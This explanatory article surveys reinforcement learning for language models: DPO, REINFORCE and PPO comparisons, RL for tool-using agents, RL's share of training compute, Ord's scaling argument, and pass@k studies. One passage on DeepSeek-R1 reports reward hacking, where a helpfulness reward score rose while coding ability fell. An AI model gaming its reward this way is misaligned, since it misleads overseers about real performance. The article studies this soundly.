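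This method, known as DPO, needs no reward model or value network, and the model generates no new answers during training. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In effect, DPO replaces reinforcement learning with a form of supervised learning on pairs of answers.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. One task was to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which were not included in this training for either model. Its summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

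These tests may not have shown PPO at its best. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they had started from when training with DPO. They instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers, a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or exceeded it.

DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs people compare cover the answers that matter. DPO usually trains on pairs that were compared before training began, so it gets no feedback on any new kind of answer the model starts to write, whereas RLHF samples and scores such answers as they appear.

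### Plain REINFORCE against PPO

DPO simplified RLHF by removing reinforcement learning. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at Cohere kept reinforcement learning but removed most of PPO. They argued that PPO's safeguards address problems that RLHF hardly has.

Their simplest method was REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole answer as one action and uses the average of all earlier rewards as the baseline. They also tested REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. If one of four attempts at the primes problem is right, it receives an advantage of 1 and each wrong attempt receives −1/3. GRPO gives the attempts advantages in the same ratio but on a different scale.

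The team trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 compared their outputs with human-written summaries or, for dialogue, with the answers that people had preferred in the data. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
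| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient, token by token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, whole answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

REINFORCE did better than PPO in every column. The large gap on Llama dialogue probably overstates REINFORCE's advantage, because PPO's answers there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE, which suggests that this PPO run had gone wrong. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative, since both methods are basic policy gradients. Treating each token as a separate action, with a learned baseline for each partial answer, did not help.

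RLOO also did better than DPO in all three tests, by 2 to 11 points. Learning from newly generated answers helped in practice, even though DPO's formula may describe the same ideal policy.

Ahmadian and colleagues attributed PPO's poor performance to the strength of the starting model. Researchers developed PPO for agents that begin with random parameters, where a single bad update can ruin the policy. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a language model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are less erratic. In their PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm. PPO also achieved higher reward when it relied less on its value network's predictions.

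These findings apply to short answers, since the prompt and answer together could have at most 512 tokens. Clipping did matter in the Qwen team's later experiments with several updates per batch.

### Why the results seemed to count against scaling

Both papers made it easier to dismiss RLHF as evidence for reinforcement learning. If a supervised loss on a fixed set of pairs could do the same job, perhaps trial and error had contributed little. If the simplest policy gradient was enough, perhaps RLHF had never involved the difficulties that made reinforcement learning hard in games and robotics, such as delayed consequences and an unfamiliar environment. On this view, RLHF worked because it was an easy special case. Ahmadian and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, and they recommended continuing to use reinforcement learning in a simpler form.

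The argument was partly right, because success on a problem with one short answer is weak evidence about a task with hundreds of dependent decisions. But that isn't evidence that reinforcement learning wouldn't scale. Anyone who concluded that it would remain a small finishing step also had to assume that a large amount of training on a one-step problem could never be worthwhile.

R1-Zero's large improvement on the AIME, after training on mathematics with verifiable rewards, disproved the assumption that the one-step form was a barrier. R1-Zero received a problem, wrote one answer and got one reward, with no outside response in between. RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* gives the same formal description for training on human feedback and training on verifiable rewards, with either a reward model's score or a verifier's output as the final reward. GRPO also gave every token in an answer the same advantage,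 which is consistent with treating the whole answer as one step.

The formula for the best policy already allowed for this. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy solves it more than 99% of the time. Reweighting the starting model's answers can thus change its performance greatly, provided that the reward identifies the right ones and training runs long enough to find them.

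Despite DPO's success, a run like R1-Zero's still needed sampling. A fixed set of preference pairs written by the starting model would have contained mostly short solutions. R1-Zero later wrote much longer answers and checked its work far more often, and training could reward those answers only because the model kept producing new attempts.

"One step" is also a slightly misleading name. A single answer may contain a plan, a mistake and a correction thousands of tokens later. The whole-answer description counts all of this as one action because only the model's own text changes along the way. When a problem requires only reasoning, that text is enough for a long series of decisions, each depending on earlier ones.

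### When the environment replies

An agent that uses tools has to respond to results it cannot write itself. It might search for flights, read the results, look for a hotel and find that nothing fits the budget. Each result affects what it should do next.

Let $a_k$ be the text that the model writes on turn $k$, $o_k$ the reply, and $h_k$ everything that came before. The probability of the whole episode is then

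$$\prod_k\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\,P(o_k\mid h_k,a_k).$$

$P$ describes the environment and doesn't depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, so it disappears from the gradient of the logarithm, leaving only the terms for the text the model wrote. A developer can therefore use a policy gradient without knowing how the environment produces its replies, and can still score the whole episode once and give every token the same advantage.

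The formula behind DPO is harder to apply to whole episodes, in which the model acts and receives replies. It would make every well-rewarded episode more likely, including those that succeeded because of a lucky reply. If a flight search fails at random one time in ten, the formula's ideal distribution would contain fewer failures, but the model cannot make the search more reliable. The problem disappears if the same action always gets the same reply, so *REBEL* extends its methods to any process with this property.

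Even in a predictable environment, an agent has more to learn than a model that only writes text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the bandit description is appealing mainly because the model needn't explore how its surroundings respond, since adding a token to a text has only one result. An agent, however, has to find out which searches return useful information and what to do when one returns nothing. Lambert suggests that discounting may become relevant again for agents, because their actions are distinct decisions with different long-term consequences.

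### Training agents to plan a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of reinforcement learning matter for long tasks that require tools. It used TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which the model receives a request with a budget and personal preferences, uses six tools to search a local database, and writes an itinerary. An itinerary succeeds only if it meets every explicit requirement and every common-sense rule, such as not inventing a hotel. Even strong general models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, succeeded less than 15% of the time.

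They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated 1,198 successful attempts by a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which averaged 10,300 tokens and nine tool calls. GRPO training then used about 1,000 other requests, with eight attempts at each and no KL penalty. The team compared four rewards:

- **Success only** is 1 for a fully correct plan and 0 otherwise.
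- **Group credit** adds separate points for meeting all the common-sense rules and all the explicit requirements.
- **Partial credit** also counts the share of individual checks that the plan passes.
- **Staged** begins with partial credit and ends with success only.

The table shows the share of 1,000 test requests for which each model produced a fully correct plan.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
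|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Then success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Then group credit | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Then partial credit | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Then staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Most importantly, the success-only reward worked well. It gave one score to an attempt with many tool calls, yet it tripled the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate and raised the smallest model's nearly fivefold. Wu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such feedback is "insufficient" for long tasks, because another reward always did slightly better. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The gaps were only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points, and with 1,000 test requests, chance could easily produce a difference of two points. Their claim that small models prefer staged rewards while larger ones prefer partial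 credit rests on similarly small differences, apart from the 5.8-point gap at 7 billion parameters.

Imitation was probably essential. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. At 6.9%, the smallest model's rate after imitation, about 44% of groups would contain one if all requests were equally hard. The choice of requests mattered for the same reason. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of difficulties, 45.3% on easy requests alone and 25.9% on hard requests alone.

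More elaborate exploration helped only the smallest model. ARPO, which starts extra branches where the model is uncertain, gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a success rate of 37.5%, compared with 30.1% for GRPO. At 7 billion parameters, ARPO reached 58.3%, below GRPO's 62.8%, and used about 50% more GPU hours. Similarly, in RLHF, simpler methods were enough when the starting model was stronger.

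The skills transferred unevenly. The team also gave the models a Wikipedia search tool and tested them on seven sets of factual questions. Training with partial credit lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 41.9% to 36.7%, while group credit raised it slightly, to 42.9%. Doubling the number of training requests for the 3-billion-parameter model improved its travel planning by less than a point but lowered its score on factual questions from 35.0% to 32.2%.

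To study an unpredictable environment, the team made tools return error messages at random during training, then tested the models with working tools. The 3-billion-parameter model lost little performance at failure rates of up to 5%, but at 10% it learned more slowly and ended with a clearly lower success rate.

TravelPlanner is still a convenient environment for training. Its searches are fast and free, and they don't change the database, so every attempt can start from the same state. When an agent sends emails or edits files, a developer has to undo the changes before the agent can try again.

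## What did reinforcement learning's small share of compute show?

Sceptics also had a simpler argument than any of the technical ones, based on how companies used their compute. Through 2023 and most of 2024, developers spent nearly all their training compute on pretraining and very little on reinforcement learning. They were competing to build the best model and could have shifted compute from one stage to the other. If longer reinforcement learning runs would have made their models much better, some developer would presumably have run them.

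### Ten thousand dollars out of $5.6 million

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to publish figures that allow a comparison. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip used for one hour) for the model's full training. Pretraining took 2.664 million of these hours, and a further stage that prepared the model for longer texts took 119,000. Post-training, which here includes both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took 5,000, or about 0.2% of the total. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, post-training cost $10,000 of the $5.576 million total.

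This figure understates the compute that went into post-training. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of R1 models that DeepSeek had trained separately, and the 5,000 hours don't include the training of those models. Like most published training costs, the figure also leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small part of research spending on compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. A method that needs many trial runs can therefore use much more compute than its share of the final run suggests.

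Developers also had ways to use human feedback that took less compute. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO with three methods that learn from existing answers. The researchers, who worked at the chip company NVIDIA, used a model with 8 billion parameters and 100,000 training samples. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 10.

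| Method | GPU hours | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only (the starting model) | – | 6.45 |
| Imitating only the highly scored answers | 27.5 | 6.05 |
| Giving highly scored answers more weight | 64 | 5.62 |
| Putting the score in the prompt | 65 | 7.06 |
| PPO | 730 | 7.02 |

In the best of the low-compute methods, a reward model scores existing answers, and the language model learns to write answers that match the score in the prompt. The developer then asks for a high score to get a good answer. In this test, the method was about as good as PPO and used 9% of the compute. A developer with these results would have had little reason to put more compute into PPO.

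### Why writing answers takes so long

Hu and colleagues wrote that PPO used so much compute because its four networks depend on each other's results, which leaves machines idle, and because the model has to generate 100,000 answers. They added that they had not fully optimised their PPO system, so better software would have narrowed the gap.

Arithmetic is not what makes generating text slow. In pretraining, a model performs about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make its prediction and four to work out the update. In reinforcement learning, it must also generate the token first. Epoch AI estimates that the total for DeepSeek's model is about eight, only a third more than in pretraining.

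A GPU can process more tokens at once in pretraining than when a model is writing. Pretraining text already exists, so the GPU can work on thousands of its tokens in parallel. When a model writes, it can't begin token 5,000 before it has chosen token 4,999. For each new token, the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and with most models it spends more time fetching than calculating. Generating many answers at once lets the GPU use each fetch for all of them, but its memory limits how many it can hold.

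Answers also differ in length. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds and one of 32,000 takes nearly 11 minutes. If the update must wait for a whole batch, one long answer can leave much of the hardware idle. Newer systems avoid some of this waiting by continuing to generate answers while other GPUs calculate the updates, although the answers then come partly from an older version of the model.

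### Low returns or a reward that broke

RLHF's small compute budget could mean that developers had tried a larger one and gained little, or that something stopped them before they could find out whether more would help. The second explanation fits better, because Gao and colleagues had found that training for too long against a reward model made the answers worse.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the same team used both kinds of reward. They trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on problems whose answers a program could check. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but the team used rewards based on preferences only in the last 400, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, the score from the reward model for helpfulness kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming problems from the contest site Codeforces.

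The argument from small compute budgets was therefore sound for the reward models of the time, but much weaker as a forecast for reinforcement learning in general. The argument depended on developers knowing what a long run with a reliable reward would achieve, and before o1 nobody had published such a run on a strong language model.

### Checking the bill for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without saying what the reinforcement learning had cost. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated it by multiplying the number of updates, questions per update, attempts per question, tokens per attempt, active parameters, and operations per parameter and token:

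$$8{,}000\times1{,}024\times64\times4{,}000\times(3.7\times10^{10})\times8\approx6\times10^{23}.$$

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, so reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute and cost about $1 million. Erdil took the numbers of questions and attempts from an earlier DeepSeek paper and said they were the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate.

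DeepSeek disclosed the cost that September, when *Nature* published its paper. The total was $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating supervised examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. R1-Zero therefore took 3.8% as many hours as V3's pretraining, and the whole project took 5.5%, about a quarter of Erdil's 20% estimate.

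Erdil's estimate of the number of attempts was much further off. He had assumed 65,536 per update, but DeepSeek used 512. Over the whole run, R1-Zero made about a hundredth of the attempts he expected but used about a fifth of the GPU time he expected, so each attempt took about 20 times as long as his calculation implied. Longer answers may explain part of this. But even if the average answer was twice as long as he assumed, the GPUs did only about a tenth as much arithmetic per hour as in pretraining, and he had considered a fivefold drop unrealistic.

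The two measures can give very different shares. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning probably used well under 1% as many operations as pretraining, but it took nearly 4% as many GPU hours, which determine the cost.

### From a few percent to more than half

OpenAI quickly increased its training compute. At the launch of o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart of AIME accuracy against training compute for o1 and o3, in which the final version of o3 had used ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters didn't say which part of training the compute covered. Epoch AI infers that it was reinforcement learning, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%. A model with so little training in total would have been very bad at such problems.

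A tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning could still leave the total small. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI predicted that if compute for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

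The first sign that reinforcement learning's share of compute was no longer small came in July 2025, when xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. By December 2026 reinforcement learning used more compute than pretraining "on balance", and much of it went into generating attempts, according to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. His example is Beam, a model from the company Reflection, which was pretrained on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs for less than four weeks and then trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of them for four weeks. The reinforcement learning produced more than 100 million attempts, about 20 times as many as in R1-Zero's training.

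| Model | Stage counted | Compared with pretraining | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 0.2% | GPU hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Reinforcement learning | Under 0.01% | Operations |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | Reinforcement learning | Under 1% | Operations |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 3.8% | GPU hours |
| Beam (Reflection) | Reinforcement learning | At least 170% | GPU hours |

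The small figures for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra come from Epoch AI, which warns against using them to estimate how much compute reinforcement learning took for o1 or o3. Both models were first trained to imitate reasoning written by other companies' models, so they needed less reinforcement learning.

Most large American developers don't publish this split. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, but that figure doesn't show how much of the training was reinforcement learning. Beam is the only model in the table with a share above 100%, so Lambert's wider claim rests largely on his own knowledge of the field.

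### What a small share bought

Using more compute for reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the extra compute was worthwhile. Epoch AI tried to measure the benefit of the first reasoning models by estimating how much more pretraining would have produced the same improvement. It fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

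On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, o1's additional training improved its score about as much as a ninefold increase in pretraining compute would have. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a central estimate of about tenfold, with individual results ranging from 1 to 100 times. To achieve these gains, the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

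Some of that return came from longer answers. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI credited about half of the gain to the extra tokens and half to the training. Epoch AI also had to guess which models shared a base model, and about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed no improvement. The estimates are rough, but the extra compute was so small that even a twofold gain would contradict the idea that a small share of compute implies a small return.

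OpenAI's later models offer similar evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from post-training alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Epoch AI thinks it quite possible that o3 was built on the newer GPT-4.1.

### An S-shaped curve

These comparisons show that early reinforcement learning produced large gains from little compute, but not how much a developer would gain by using ten times more. In pretraining, companies could forecast such gains from small runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make similar forecasts for reinforcement learning. The work, much of it done at Meta, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA GB200s, including one run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

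They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept another 1,000 aside. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of the 1,000 problems, and they recorded the share of correct answers. They found that this share followed

$$R_C=R_0+(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far and $R_C$ is the success rate at that point. $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that produces half of the possible gain. The exponent $B$ determines how steep the curve is around $C_{\text{mid}}$.

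Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with $B=2$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ equal to 2,000 GPU hours.

| GPU hours | Share of the possible gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 52% |
| 8,000 | 94% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 59% |

Doubling the compute from 2,000 to 4,000 hours adds 12 points, while doubling it from 8,000 to 16,000 adds less than two. A developer who stopped at 1,000 hours would have seen only a fifth of the possible gain.

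To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and predicted the rest. The results stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 hours. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, predicting its results at 45,000 hours from the first 16,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave similar ceilings, with an error margin of about 0.02.

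However, the forecasts extended to only two or three times the compute covered by the data, whereas OpenAI's pretraining forecast for GPT-4 had extended to at least 10,000 times. The fits also left out roughly the first 1,500 hours, where the results didn't follow the curve reliably, and they predicted performance on problems much like those used for training. Khatri and colleagues also saw improvement on the AIME but did not try to forecast it.

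The ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training programs, and in one comparison it raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. The team combined its best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and undoing any one of them usually lowered the ceiling only slightly.

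Short runs could also be misleading. Small batches of problems looked better early on but levelled off sooner than large ones. Raising the limit on answers from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A developer who compared methods only on short runs would have chosen the worse option in both cases. This is another reason to distrust conclusions drawn from the tiny reinforcement learning budgets of 2023.

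The study also gives the sceptics some support, since a run with a fixed model and fixed problems reaches a ceiling that it can't pass with more compute alone. But developers can raise the ceiling by changing what they train. Llama 4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

### Ord's factor of 10,000

Toby Ord accepts that reinforcement learning at first produced large gains for little compute, but argues that this period is nearly over. His evidence comes mainly from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against inference compute, which the model uses when it answers. In both charts, the compute axis is logarithmic and covers about a hundredfold increase.

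A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore added about half as much accuracy, so it takes twice as many tenfold increases to get the same gain. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

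He checked this against the chart from o3's launch, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold. The two charts support a figure of roughly this size, but not an exact one. The rise from 20% to 80% takes between about 4,000 and 11,000 times the compute, depending on the chart and on whether one draws a straight line or an S-curve through the points.

Ord also compared models by how many tokens they used to reach the same score. In OpenAI's charts, o1 used about three times as many as o3, which had ten times the training. That fits his rule, since three is roughly the square root of ten. The ratio between o3 and GPT-5 was about the same on two other benchmarks, and he suggests that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, so the second comparison can't confirm the rule.

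Reinforcement learning's poor return on compute hardly mattered while it used only a tiny part of the budget. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute, the total changes as follows.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

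Each row brings the same improvement under Ord's rule, but the early rows add almost nothing to the total cost of training, while the later ones multiply it by nearly ten. In November 2025 he estimated that the compute used for reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling that total. He expected a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase to bring another jump or two, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

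Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, that would use five years of the world's electricity. This is his most dramatic figure and also his least certain. Each GPT generation took about 100 times more pretraining than the last, and Ord relied on two earlier estimates that matching the resulting gain takes about 1,000 times more inference. One of those estimates comes from programs that play board games. To convert inference to reinforcement learning, he doubled the number of tenfold increases from three to six, and he called the result an educated guess.

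He also argued that reinforcement learning could make models much more expensive to use. In his reading of Anthropic's models, it made a model slightly better at a given length of answer, but its main effect was to let the model make good use of answers about 30 times as long. A company might then pay 1% more for training, which happens once, and 30 times as much for every answer the model gives.

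### Thin data and better algorithms

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replied to both parts. It agreed that reinforcement learning's gains come largely from longer answers, and that for a task a model can already solve by thinking longer, more inference is often the better use of compute. But it argued that the evidence for the factor of 10,000 was thin. Ord had read slopes from a handful of points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis, although a later version did. Such slopes often depend on details that OpenAI has not published.

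Epoch AI's stronger objection was that better algorithms can change the slope. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If a doubling of the slope carried over to OpenAI's scale, it would halve the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, so a gain that had needed 10,000 times more compute would need only 100 times more. Epoch AI also thought that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning at the time of o1 and o3, because it was still a small part of the total cost.

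ScaleRL is only limited evidence on this point. One of its fits has a $B$ of about 2, which means that a model goes from 20% to 80% of its possible gain with only four times the compute. On a curve from 0 to 100%, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would correspond to a $B$ of about 0.3. The difference is too large to credit to a better algorithm. Khatri and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on one set of problems, so its performance rose quickly towards a low ceiling, whereas OpenAI's results improved slowly but kept improving over four tenfold increases in compute. Epoch AI itself notes that the two are not directly comparable.

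A better algorithm changes Ord's conclusion about the long run only if it makes the curve steeper or raises its ceiling. A method that reaches every score with a third of the compute shifts the whole curve to the left and saves the developer two-thirds of the cost once, but the next gain in score still takes as many tenfold increases in compute as before. A steady series of such savings could still postpone Ord's conclusion for years.

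Epoch AI has better data on the cost of using models. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each token cost more with the newer model, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch estimated that, for models in general, the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It acknowledged that this may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

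Prices fall, so an expensive ability soon becomes cheap, which addresses Ord's worry about how long the burden lasts. His question about the next improvement at the frontier remains, because a developer pays the full price for it at the start.

Beam's budget shows that at least one company used more than a negligible amount of compute on reinforcement learning. It doesn't show what the extra compute achieved. Measuring that would take a series of runs of different lengths from the same base model, which few outside researchers could pay for. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) says that the resources needed for a complete post-training run are putting it out of reach, much as they did for pretraining at the beginning of 2023.

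## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Higher scores and larger budgets did not resolve the concern that training after pretraining might only help a model choose more reliably among things it can already do. This concern has outlasted the other doubts because it is consistent with almost any gain in accuracy.

### One thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known form of this doubt, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use. They reasoned that if this is true, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

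"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, and wrote most of the other 250 themselves. The questions covered many subjects, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

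Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

This is good evidence that a model needs few examples to learn an assistant's manner. It is much weaker evidence about capabilities, because the crowd workers chose the answers they preferred and did not grade solutions to hard problems. The comparison with DaVinci003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models also differed in pretraining.

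The hypothesis is also hard to test as stated. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that it leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Supporters have cited three different kinds of evidence: training on few examples, training few parameters and using well-designed prompts. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. Most experiments on reasoning models have used a simpler measure, the number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem.

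### How pass@k can fall while accuracy rises

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a large k, it measures what share of problems a model can solve at all, including those it rarely gets right.

Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually sample a larger number $n$ and count the correct ones, $c$. The chance that a random choice of k answers from these includes a correct one is

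$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, the estimate for pass@5 is 78%.

Suppose a test has two problems. The model can solve problem A with algebra, but it can solve problem B only by listing every case. Training rewards algebra on many problems like A, so the model uses algebra more often and almost stops listing cases.

| | Before training | After training |
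|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 20% | 90% |
| Success rate on B | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Pass@1 | 10% | 45% |
| Pass@1000 | 99.7% | 50.5% |

Accuracy has more than quadrupled. But with a thousand attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model nearly always fails on B.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after training with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and image reasoning tests. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models usually overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

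They also followed a single run, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems and testing it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

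Yue and colleagues compared a base model with its trained version on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024. The base model could solve 23 problems and the trained model 19, all of which the base model could also solve. They concluded that the training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but gave it no new ways of reasoning.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The result also held on programming problems, whose tests are very hard to pass by guessing. The trained model's answers were less varied than the base model's, but making its sampling more random closed only part of the performance gap.

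By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model at every k tested. Models of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems, but the study's reinforcement learning runs did not teach them to.

The table suggests that some of the narrowing may come from training too long on too few problems. With 128 problems in each step, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times by step 450. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on these problems but only 3 points on new ones, and most of the fall in pass@256 on new problems came in the same period.

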